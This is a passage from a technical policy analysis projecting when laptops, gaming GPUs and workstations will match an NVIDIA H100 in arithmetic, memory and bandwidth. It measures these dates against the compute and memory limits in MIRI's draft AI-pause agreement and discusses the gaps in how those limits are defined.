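Most laptop owners have neither a gaming laptop nor a $3,000 model for AI work. The newest ordinary laptops contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a small circuit that runs AI features such as background blur in video calls without draining the battery. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot+ label for AI-capable Windows PCs in 2024, it required an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS).

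Chipmakers usually quote NPU speeds for 8-bit integers. If the 40 TOPS figure is for dense computation, the TPP is 320, or 0.02 of an H100's, and 792 such laptops together would pass the 16-H100 line. If the figure assumes sparsity, the TPP is 160.

Measurements of Apple's equivalent give nearly the same score. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) estimated a peak of about 19.6 TFLOP/s in FP16 for the M5 generation's NPU, which is a TPP of 314. A single program reached only about 9.5 TFLOP/s in matrix multiplication, so software may get half the peak or less.

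An ordinary laptop's graphics unit can also do AI arithmetic. The basic M5 has ten graphics cores, a quarter as many as the M5 Max. If each core is as fast as the M5 Max's, the ten together have a TPP of about 260, and the whole laptop scores nearly 0.04. Few ordinary Windows laptops from before 2026 are likely to do better.

As with the median gaming PC, the projection starts from the present, December 2026. It generously assumes that the typical laptop already has a 40 TOPS NPU. The H100's TPP is 49 times as high, so laptops need 5.6 more doublings to match it.

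| Rate | Doubling time, years | Date when the ordinary laptop matches an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.43 | Late 2034 |
| Apple's NPUs, M1 to M5 | 2.1 | 2038 |
| Middle | 2.3 | Late 2039 |
| Efficiency of general GPUs | 2.7 | Early 2042 |
| Efficiency of machine-learning GPUs | 3.0 | Late 2043 |

The 2.1-year figure comes from *Apple Neural Engine*, which puts the M5's NPU at nearly five times the speed of the one in the M1, released five years earlier. One of those speeds is measured and the other is projected, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that NPUs have improved at about the middle rate. Including the graphics unit would make the middle-rate date about two years earlier. Older laptops still in use make it later, since many people own machines from before the Copilot+ label. A reasonable estimate is around 2040, give or take several years.

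Faster chips could spread to ordinary laptops sooner than this. RTX Spark already has about six times the TPP of a 40 TOPS NPU, and at the middle rate ordinary laptops would reach its level in early 2033. In *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026), the market research firm IDC did not expect RTX Spark to become mainstream soon. It thought mostly developers and creative professionals would buy RTX Spark, partly because memory had become expensive. IDC also noted that few developers had written software for NPUs, which gives laptop makers less reason to enlarge them.

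Ordinary laptops matter most for a monitoring threshold because so many people own them, and a treaty that covered them would impose the heavy burden that Scher warned of. Scher guessed that laptops trail the H100 by a factor of 3 to 300, which fits these scores. The best gaming laptop trails by a factor of a little over 4 on its advertised score, the Copilot+ minimum by about 50, and older machines by more.

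Large groups of ordinary laptops could exceed the draft's limit long before a single laptop matches the H100. The draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster, so on a literal reading, an office with 800 Copilot+ laptops may already be over the limit. At the middle rate, the number needed falls to about 200 by mid-2031, roughly as many as a small company has. By about 2040 it would be 17, fewer than many school classrooms have.

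## How the choice of number format moves the dates

The projected dates for gaming cards, workstations and laptops all use TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its inputs. Other reasonable ways of comparing chips can move a date by years. The table below applies different measures to the same device, an RTX 5090 launched in January 2025.

| Measure | RTX 5090 | H100 | Gap | Fast rate (1.43 years) | Middle rate (2.3 years) | Since the RTX 2080 Ti (3.4 years) | Last generation only (6.7 years) |
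|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit with 32-bit totals, TFLOP/s | 209.5 | 989 | 4.7 | April 2028 | March 2030 | September 2032 | Early 2040 |
| TPP | 6,704 | 15,824 | 2.36 | November 2026 | December 2027 | April 2029 | May 2033 |
| Fastest format of each chip, TFLOP/s | 1,676 (FP4) | 1,979 (FP8) | 1.18 | June 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |

Each gap is half the one above it, so moving down one measure makes the date 2.3 years earlier at the middle rate and 6.7 years earlier at the pace of the last gaming generation.

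The 16-bit measure reflects ordinary 16-bit training, in which programs keep their running totals in 32 bits. A gaming card cannot train any faster than this in BF16, researchers' usual reference format, because NVIDIA lists BF16 on the RTX 5090 only with 32-bit totals. TPP rates the card higher because it uses the card's full speed, which in FP16 requires 16-bit totals.

The last measure lets each chip use its fastest format. For the H100 that is FP8, since NVIDIA lists no FP4 speed for it. All four projected dates have passed without a match, because NVIDIA has released no new gaming flagship since the RTX 5090. The next flagship needs a gain of only 18% to match the H100, and the smallest gain in any generation since 2018 was 25%, so it will almost certainly match the H100 on this measure, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2028.

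If each generation instead improves by the average of 54%, the first successor to the RTX 5090 matches the H100 in the fastest format, the second matches it in TPP, and the fourth matches it in 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals. With launches every two years, the fourth would arrive around 2033 or 2034.

Published figures are not always labeled with the measure they use. Epoch AI lists the RTX 4090 at about 330 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, measured with 16-bit totals. Puget Systems, a workstation builder that reviewed the RTX 50 series in early 2025, gives 165.2 for the same card. Someone who takes a starting point from one source and checks it against the other could be off by one doubling time.

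### The accumulation limit

A 16-bit total can lose small additions. FP16 keeps about 11 significant bits, so once a total reaches 2,048, adding 1 leaves it unchanged. A program that added 8,192 ones in FP16, one at a time, would get 2,048. Sums of this length are normal in large models. The errors are usually smaller than in this example because chips add numbers in groups and the products being summed vary in size and sign.

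If NVIDIA let its next gaming card run at full speed with 32-bit totals, as its professional card already does, the 16-bit dates would become as early as the TPP dates without any progress in chip manufacturing.

The half-speed limit does not apply to FP4. NVIDIA rates the card at 1,676 TFLOP/s in FP4 with 32-bit totals, eight times its BF16 speed. On the GB200, a data-center product, FP4 is four times as fast as BF16. Switching from BF16 to FP4 therefore speeds up gaming cards twice as much as the GB200, because they gain from escaping the limit as well as from the shorter numbers.

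### When multiplying by bit length fails

TPP is supposed to stay the same when a chip switches formats. The table below shows how well that holds with 32-bit totals in every format:

| TPP with 32-bit totals | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | none |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,061 | 8,061 | 8,061 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 3,352 | 6,704 |
| B300 (in the DGX Station) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

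The correction works for the H100 and the professional card but not for the RTX 5090, whose score doubles in FP4 because the accumulation limit no longer applies. Under a rule that counted only operations with 32-bit accumulation, the card would therefore still score 6,704 unless the rule also excluded FP4.

It also fails for the B300, because NVIDIA made that chip's FP4 disproportionately fast, about 3.1 times as fast as FP8 in the specifications Del Sozzo and colleagues used. They treat the chip as an exception.

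The same design in a gaming card would bring its TPP date forward. A successor with the average gain of 54% would reach 0.65 of an H100's TPP. If its FP4 were three times as fast as its FP8 with 16-bit totals, instead of twice, it would reach 0.98. The change would not speed up 16-bit formats, so a program that could not use FP4 would not benefit.

TPP also gives an operation on 4-bit numbers half the weight of one on 8-bit numbers. Whether this is fair depends on how well models train in FP4.

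### Evidence on 8-bit training

The Chinese company DeepSeek made FP8 training widely known with DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. In tests on smaller models, using FP8 instead of BF16 changed the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by less than 0.25%.

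DeepSeek found that the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. It therefore moved partial totals to the general-purpose cores at regular intervals and added them there in 32 bits. This suggests that FP8 training also needs precise totals, which would limit an RTX 5090 to 419 TFLOP/s and leave the H100 4.7 times as fast.

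### Evidence on 4-bit training

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes FP8 training as widely adopted. For the paper, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format and compared it with a version trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

The FP4 and FP8 models had similar scores on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding, the FP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspected might be noise in the evaluation.

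FP4 needs a good deal of help to get this far. It can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so NVIDIA combined several techniques:

- NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the format, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the eight magnitudes to fit that block.
- A mathematical transform spreads unusually large values over their neighbors, so that one outlier does not force the rest of its block to zero.
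- Random rounding prevents a steady bias in the gradients, the signals that tell the model how to change. A value of 2.25 becomes 2 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time, which is right on average.
- About 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in a more precise format.

When NVIDIA removed any one of these from the 12-billion-parameter run, the loss got worse. The block size and scale factors matter too. With MXFP4, an industry-standard format with larger blocks and coarser scale factors, an 8-billion-parameter model ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more training data to match NVFP4.

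NVIDIA has since used FP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active per token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA switched copies of the larger model to BF16 at three points in training, trained each for another 74 billion tokens, and found an average loss difference below 0.4%. This shows how much switching partway lowers the loss, but NVIDIA did not train a copy in BF16 from the start, which might have done better still.

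The 550-billion-parameter run became unstable twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits, a change meant to save time. Going back to 32 bits fixed the problem. These sums are separate from the totals inside a matrix multiplication, but they too needed more bits than the numbers being added. The second failure came at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found its cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so FP4 was probably not the immediate cause.

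Other work from 2026 suggests that FP4 training is usable but unfinished. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes, but its 8-billion-parameter model still failed after 300 billion tokens when every layer ran in FP4. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so shorter tests may rank them wrongly.

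*Full-Stack FP4* (2026), one of those short tests, covered only 64 billion tokens. It extended FP4 to parts of training that NVIDIA's recipe leaves in higher precision, including attention and the optimizer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten FP4 recipes on one model and found large differences between them.

| Study | Parameters, billions | Training tokens | Loss above the reference |
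|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 | 10 trillion | Slightly over 1.5% (against FP8) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 | 20 trillion | Below 0.4% (after switching to BF16) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 | 1 trillion | Below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 | 1 trillion | Below 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 | 64 billion | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 | 160 billion | 0.87% to 6.53%, depending on the recipe |

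The reference is BF16 unless the table gives another. The gap from the reference does not seem to grow with model size. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 124 billion parameters. In a separate series of small models, it found that the gap shrank as training compute rose but did not disappear.

The MXFP4 comparison gives a rough idea of how much extra training such gaps require. There, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more training data. If the same relationship held elsewhere, making up a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more training, far less than FP4's gain in speed.

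Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run FP4. Huawei is also working on 4-bit training, but *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) only emulated the format, so it tested accuracy but not speed.

### Which format is the right one

The draft agreement's threshold uses the TPP formula, so TPP is the measure to use when applying the agreement. The best measure of what a gaming card can do in practice depends on the job.

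FP4 is already good enough for running trained models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's FP4 version of a 120-billion-parameter model kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy over 36 tests. It ran 2.43 times as fast, well short of the fourfold difference in rated speed. Software has also improved since February 2025, when Puget Systems found almost no FP4 support in the programs that owners of gaming cards use. NVIDIA now publishes FP4 versions of its own models.

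Training is harder to judge, because an FP4 run is never entirely in FP4. NVIDIA's recipe leaves about 15% of the layers in BF16, where a gaming card is an eighth as fast. If every layer does the same amount of arithmetic, those few layers take almost 60% of the card's time:

0.85 ÷ 1,676 + 0.15 ÷ 209.5 = 1 ÷ 818

The card then averages 818 TFLOP/s instead of 1,676. An H100 that does 95% of its work in FP8 and the rest in BF16, roughly like the FP8 model in NVIDIA's comparison, averages about 1,885 TFLOP/s. That is a 2.3-fold gap, almost the same as the TPP gap, and at the middle rate it would close in November 2027. If the sensitive layers ran in FP8 instead, which NVIDIA considers an option, the gap would shrink to 1.6-fold.

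TPP therefore seems a reasonable guide to FP4 training on gaming cards, though partly by coincidence. It undervalues FP4 operations but also ignores the slow layers, and the two errors cancel. The 16-bit measure is better for programs that still need BF16 throughout. The fastest-format measure is an upper limit that no current training recipe reaches.

### If FP4 training became standard

If training switched to FP4, the H100 would become a poor unit of measurement, because newer chips can run faster in FP4 and the H100 cannot. The draft's threshold would also allow more training than the draft's calculations show.

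A group of 37 RTX 5090s stays just under the TPP limit, but its peak FP4 speed is twice the FP8 speed of the 16 H100s. At the 50% utilization that Scher and colleagues assumed, it would perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in less than four days, compared with 7.3 days for the H100s, and would reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> in about one year instead of two. These times assume that the coalition counts a 4-bit operation the same as any other.

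In practice, the gaming cards would take longer because of their slower BF16 layers and weaker connections. But newer data-center chips have neither problem, and TPP counts their FP4 operations at the same reduced weight. To keep the two-year margin, a coalition would have to give FP4 more weight or lower the limit.

### The argument against mixing formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law compares performance across progressively shorter number formats. Bit lengths cannot keep shrinking, and shorter formats suit fewer computations. They estimate that mixing formats this way nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The same objection applies to any trend that starts in FP16 and ends in FP4.

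Comparing gaming cards in different number formats can greatly exaggerate how fast they improve. The RTX 3090 of 2020 does 71.2 TFLOP/s in FP16 with 32-bit accumulation, and the RTX 5090 does 1,676 TFLOP/s in FP4. That is a 24-fold gain in 4.35 years, or a doubling time of just under one year. Measured in TPP, the same two cards give a doubling time of 2.8 years. To continue the faster trend, NVIDIA would soon need 2-bit numbers, which have at most four values, and then 1-bit numbers, which can't be shortened further.

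The gain from FP4 is real, although the objection is right about growth rates. The Nemotron models show that FP4 can train large models with little loss of quality. It makes sense to count the change of format once, in the starting gap, and to use a growth rate that excludes such changes. The middle rate mostly excludes them, since Epoch AI keeps FP8 and FP4 out of its 16-bit series. Combining the fastest-format gap with a rate like that of Huang's law would count the same improvement twice.

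### Conclusions that hold in every format

Gaming cards remain ahead of laptops when each chip is measured in its fastest number format. The RTX 5090 Laptop GPU reaches 0.46 of an H100 and an RTX Spark laptop 0.25, twice their TPP shares, but the desktop RTX 5090 also doubles, to 0.85. An ordinary laptop whose AI unit works with 8-bit integers gains nothing. It trails the H100 by a factor of 49 on either measure, so its estimated date remains around 2040. Adding FP4 would bring that date forward by only about one doubling time.

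The date for professional cards depends on the format. The RTX PRO 6000 does 2,015 TFLOP/s in FP4, slightly more than the H100's 1,979 in FP8, so by that measure a single workstation card matched the H100 in spring 2025. In TPP or 16-bit arithmetic, the card has about half the H100's performance. For gaming cards, the projected date is either the release of the next flagship or sometime in the 2030s, depending on the format.

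The choice of number format matters less for someone willing to buy many cards. Matching 16 H100s takes 19 RTX 5090s in the fastest format, 38 by TPP and 76 in 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals. At the launch price, those cards would cost about $38,000, $76,000 and $152,000 respectively. Even the highest figure is less than a third of what 16 H100s cost in 2025.

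## Memory capacity and bandwidth as separate tests

Two chips with the same TPP can differ a lot in usefulness because of their memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 runs a model with 70 billion parameters up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200's bandwidth at 4.8 TB/s, only 1.4 times the H100's, so bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The rest likely comes from capacity, because the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, which leaves room to serve more users at once.

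Consumer devices rank very differently on memory than on arithmetic:

| Device | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB/s | Share of an H100's memory | Share of its bandwidth | Share of its TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 1,792 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 | 614 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

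The MacBook Pro has the lowest TPP in the table but four times as much memory as the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 has about three times the MacBook Pro's bandwidth.

### When a model does not fit

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, needs 35 GB for the parameters alone and about 40 GB with the extra data that 4-bit formats carry. It fills half of an H100's memory but is 8 GB too large for an RTX 5090.

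The owner of the RTX 5090 could keep the last 8 GB in the computer's main memory and send it to the card whenever the card needs it. The card's expansion slot carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. To write one token, the card has to read every parameter once, so the time per token is at least

32 GB ÷ 1,792 GB/s + 8 GB ÷ 64 GB/s = 0.018 + 0.125 = 0.143 seconds

When a fifth of the model doesn't fit on the card, the speed is seven tokens per second, compared with a limit of 45 if the whole model fit. That fifth accounts for seven eighths of the time spent on each token.

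Training a model needs far more memory per parameter than running it does. In a common 16-bit setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient another 2, and the 32-bit values used to update it another 12. At 16 bytes per parameter, an H100 can hold at most 5 billion parameters, an RTX 5090 2 billion and a 128 GB laptop 8 billion, before counting any intermediate results. Anyone training a larger model has to split it across devices or move data in and out of slower memory. If the model is split, training speed is also limited by the links between machines, which peak figures don't include.

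A GPU with only 32 GB of memory can still run strong models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest models in that comparison had about 33 billion parameters. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

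### When gaming cards will have 80 GB

The crossing-date formula also works for memory. An H100 has 2.5 times the RTX 5090's memory, a gap of 1.32 doublings. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the memory of machine-learning chips doubled every 4 years, with a 90% interval of 3 to 6 years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. The difference between these rates is often called the memory wall.

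| Growth record | Doubling time, years | Gaming card with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in general (Epoch AI) | 3.04 | February 2029 |
| NVIDIA data-center GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 3.3 to 3.4 | Mid-2029 |
| Machine-learning hardware (Epoch AI) | 4 | May 2030 |
| GeForce flagships since the RTX 3090 | 10.5 | Late 2038 |

The last row is based on a single increase, from 24 GB on the RTX 3090 (2020) and RTX 4090 to 32 GB on the RTX 5090 (2025). Starting with the RTX 2080 Ti, which had 11 GB in 2018, gives a shorter doubling time of 4.1 years and an earlier date of mid-2030. Most of the growth over that longer period also came in one step, from the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 3090.

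Memory in gaming cards will probably improve more slowly than the data-center trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that NVIDIA began switching its data-center GPUs to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016, which increased both capacity and speed. Desktop cards missed that gain because they still use GDDR, a cheaper, slower graphics memory.

NVIDIA could sell an 80 GB gaming card much sooner than any of these dates, because the RTX PRO 6000 already combines the RTX 5090's chip with 96 GB of GDDR memory. But that memory helps justify the professional card's higher price, so NVIDIA has a commercial reason to wait. A date in the 2030s is therefore more likely than 2029.

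Laptops with unified memory already exceed the H100 in memory capacity. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* records that Apple's top MacBook Pro has offered 128 GB since the M3 Max of November 2023. The processor and other programs share this memory, but even if they take a quarter of it, 96 GB remains for a model.

Apple kept the 128 GB maximum for the M4 Max and the M5 Max, so the laptop record shows no growth. Laptops had already passed the H100's memory capacity, so this doesn't change the crossing date. It does limit what owners can run, and improvements there have come from better models. In May 2026, the best open model that fit in 128 GB was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. A compressed version takes up 80.8 GB, about as much as an H100's entire memory, and leaves more than 40 GB of the laptop's memory for everything else.

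### When the memory is too slow

The same 70-billion-parameter model shows the other limit. A chip that answers one user at a time has to read all 40 GB for every token it writes, so its speed cannot exceed its bandwidth divided by 40 GB:

| Device | Upper limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| H100 | 84 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 45 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 15 |
| DGX Spark | 7 |

Real speeds are somewhat lower. The M4 Max's bandwidth of 546 GB/s limits it to just under 14 tokens per second, but *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives a range of 8 to 12 for models of this size.

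Faster arithmetic would hardly help here. Generating a token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. The M5 Max could do them in 2 milliseconds at its measured speed of 65.6 TFLOP/s, but reading the parameters takes 65 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle about 97% of the time.

Serving many users at once reduces the memory bandwidth needed per user, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. For a single user, the model performs only 3.5 operations per byte read, whereas an H100 must perform about 295 to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. Reaching that level would take about 84 simultaneous users. Training benefits in the same way because it also processes many tokens together.

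Newer mixture-of-experts models also need less bandwidth, because each token uses only a small part of the parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and an M4 Max runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second. The whole model still has to be in memory, where it takes up 63 GB. Such models suit laptops with a lot of slow memory better than gaming cards with a little fast memory.

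### When consumer devices will match the H100's bandwidth

Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of machine-learning chips doubled about every 4 years, nearly the same rate as memory capacity. The table applies that rate to each device and, where data exist, also applies the past growth rate of the device's own product line.

| Device | H100's bandwidth relative to it | Date at 4 years per doubling | Date from its own record |
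|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1.9 times | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1.9 times | Late 2028 | |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra (if twice the M5 Max) | 2.7 times | Mid-2032 | |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 5.5 times | Around January 2036 | Mid-2035 |
| DGX Spark | 12 times | 2040 | |

The record for gaming cards starts with the RTX 3090, which had 936 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The two dates are close to each other and to the 2028 and 2029 dates for gaming cards' arithmetic performance.

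The Apple trend is based on three chips: the M3 Max with 400 GB/s, the M4 Max with 546 and the M5 Max with 614. Bandwidth grew 54% in 2.3 years, a doubling time of 3.8 years. But the M1 Max already had 400 GB/s in October 2021, and measuring from there gives a doubling time of 7.1 years and a projected date of 2043 for matching the H100's bandwidth. The mid-2030s therefore look optimistic for laptops, unless Apple changes the type of memory it uses.

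Because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, the first gaming card to match the H100's TPP may still be behind on memory. If that card came out in December 2027, the middle-rate date, and its memory followed the four-year trends, it would have about 52 GB of memory and 2.9 TB/s of bandwidth.

### The 1,280 GB limit

MIRI's draft agreement originally counted only arithmetic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026 to make one kind of evasion harder. Someone could secretly collect thousands of chips and split them into small groups, or nodes, in different places, each below 16 H100-equivalents. Each node would train on its own part of the data and exchange results with the others over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, but an owner caught with a single node could deny that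 it belonged to anything larger.

MIRI reviewed the research on distributed training and built a simulator that extends published results to larger networks. MIRI concluded that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model with distributed training and requires five times as many nodes. More nodes require more sites and technicians, and any of those technicians might report the operation.

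The limit restricts chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. The A100, the H100's predecessor, came with up to 80 GB but has about a third of the H100's TPP. The old rule allowed 50 A100s in an unregistered node, and the new one allows 16. For the H200, the number falls from 16 to 9. MIRI's factor of five is larger than the reduction in either example. Its post does not give the hardware or assumptions behind that figure, so the direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size.

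Consumer devices with a lot of memory fall under the same limit. Forty RTX 5090s or ten 128 GB laptops have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so adding one more of either would exceed the limit. This makes no difference for the gaming cards, because 38 of them already exceed the computing limit. But it takes 242 M5 Max laptops to exceed the computing limit, 22 times the number needed to exceed the memory limit.

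Few individuals own eleven such laptops, but a small software company or a university laboratory might. At their original price, the eleven DGX Sparks needed to exceed the memory limit cost about $44,000, compared with $508,000 for the 127 needed to exceed the computing limit. The memory limit therefore leaves much less margin against the accidental violations that MIRI wanted to rule out.

### High-bandwidth memory or accelerator memory

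Whether those laptops count depends on how the rule defines memory. MIRI's post describes the new rule as covering clusters with more than 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory", but the definition itself refers to "accelerator memory" and sets no minimum bandwidth.

High-bandwidth memory is the name of a specific technology. Epoch AI describes it as one of the two core components of an AI chip, alongside the logic die that does the computing. Among the machines compared here, only those with data-center chips, such as the DGX Station, have it. Gaming and professional cards use GDDR, and unified-memory machines use a low-power variant of ordinary computer memory.

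"Accelerator memory" is broader but less precise. It clearly includes the memory on a graphics card, but it is unclear whether it also includes the memory in a MacBook Pro, which the graphics unit and the processor share. The table shows how many devices it takes to exceed the memory limit under each interpretation.

| Device | To exceed the computing limit | If only HBM counts | If only memory on a separate card counts | If all memory the graphics unit can use counts |
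|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | No limit | 41 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | No limit | 14 | 14 |
| DGX Spark | 127 | No limit | No limit | 11 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 128 GB | 242 | No limit | No limit | 11 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495, 192 GB | 260 | No limit | No limit | 7 |
| Ordinary Copilot+ laptop, 16 GB | 792 | No limit | No limit | 81 |

On the broadest reading, an office with 81 ordinary laptops would have to register, at a tenth of the number that the computing limit requires. (This column counts the shared memory of built-in graphics, but not the main memory that a separate card can reach through its slot.)

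The narrowest reading would protect laptop owners but leave a gap. An evader could put 31 RTX PRO 6000s in one node without exceeding the computing limit, and the node would have almost 3,000 GB of fast memory, more than twice what the rule is supposed to allow. Counting the memory on separate cards would close this gap without affecting laptops that have unified memory, so it seems closest to what MIRI intended.

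A coalition could also count only memory above a minimum speed. A minimum of 1 TB/s would include the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 and leave out the M5 Max. But Apple's laptops would pass 1 TB/s in late 2028 if their memory speed kept rising at the pace from the M3 Max to the M5 Max.

### Measures that combine arithmetic and memory

Instead of setting separate limits on memory capacity and bandwidth, a rule could use a single score that reflects both. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced such a score for Epoch AI, called the Inference Performance Index. It compares how well chips run models, and accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s.

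The results differ greatly from a ranking by arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index gives NVIDIA's GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long, multi-step tasks. The GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100's. The links between GPUs also have a large effect, as the same generation of chip scores about 1.9 times as high per GPU when NVIDIA connects it in groups of 72 rather than groups of eight.

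A separate benchmark supports this. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 could support 57.5 agents at once, compared with only 1.4 for each H200. Part of that difference may come from the GB300's support for FP4, which the H200 lacks.

Growth rates also depend on what is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6 times, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Both figures depend partly on the number of chips sold, so neither gives a doubling time for a single device.

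A much simpler calculation shows how consumer devices would rank. Suppose one user gives a model a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. The device processes the whole prompt together, so arithmetic sets the time for that part. It writes the answer one token at a time, so bandwidth sets the time for the rest:

time = prompt operations ÷ FLOP/s + 500 × (model size ÷ bandwidth)

The table uses 16-bit arithmetic speeds and two models in 4-bit storage, a 27-billion-parameter model (15 GB) and the earlier 70-billion-parameter model (40 GB). The calculations assume that each device reaches its rated speeds, except for the M5 Max's arithmetic speed, which is a measured value.

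| Device | 15 GB model, seconds | Share of an H100's speed | 40 GB model, seconds | Share of an H100's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.7 | 1 | 7.1 | 1 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 5.0 | 0.53 | 13 | 0.53 |
| RTX 5090 | 5.2 | 0.51 | 74 | 0.10 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 19 | 0.14 | 50 | 0.14 |
| DGX Spark | 31 | 0.09 | 82 | 0.09 |

With the smaller model, the RTX 5090 does better than its TPP share of 0.42, but with the larger one it drops behind the MacBook Pro, because 8 GB of the model has to pass through the expansion slot for every token. The MacBook Pro beats the DGX Spark with both models, although it has about half the TPP.

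For the smaller model, the dates are close to the bandwidth dates. If arithmetic doubles every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4, a gaming card would match the H100 in mid-2028 and a MacBook Pro in late 2035. For the larger model, the date for a gaming card depends mainly on when NVIDIA sells one with more than 40 GB of memory.

This calculation covers one user on one device, the most favorable case for consumer hardware. A measure like Li's, which also counts the links between chips, would probably put gaming cards further behind because they lack NVLink. Independent tests may eventually replace such estimates. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* listed benchmarks for portable devices and workstations as planned for later that year.

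A combined score would be harder to use in a treaty because it depends on the model, the workload and how the chips are configured. In the table above, changing the model cuts the RTX 5090's score by a factor of five. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can have very different capabilities in different configurations, and gives the example of an NVIDIA system in which some GPUs process prompts and others generate the answers, which raises utilization without changing any chip's peak speed. Inspectors can check TPP and gigabytes against a specification sheet, but to apply a combined score they would first have to agree on a standard job and keep it up to date as models change.

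## What could delay or hasten the crossing

The projected dates assume that past growth rates will continue, but the causes of that growth can weaken or strengthen. The crossing could be delayed because transistors are getting harder to shrink and because, in 2026, the AI boom is diverting memory and chips from consumer hardware. Demand for running AI at home could hasten it.

### Physical limits

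Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip, and each operation usually takes less energy. But transistors can't keep shrinking forever. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, estimated when they would stop shrinking and how fast GPUs would be by then.

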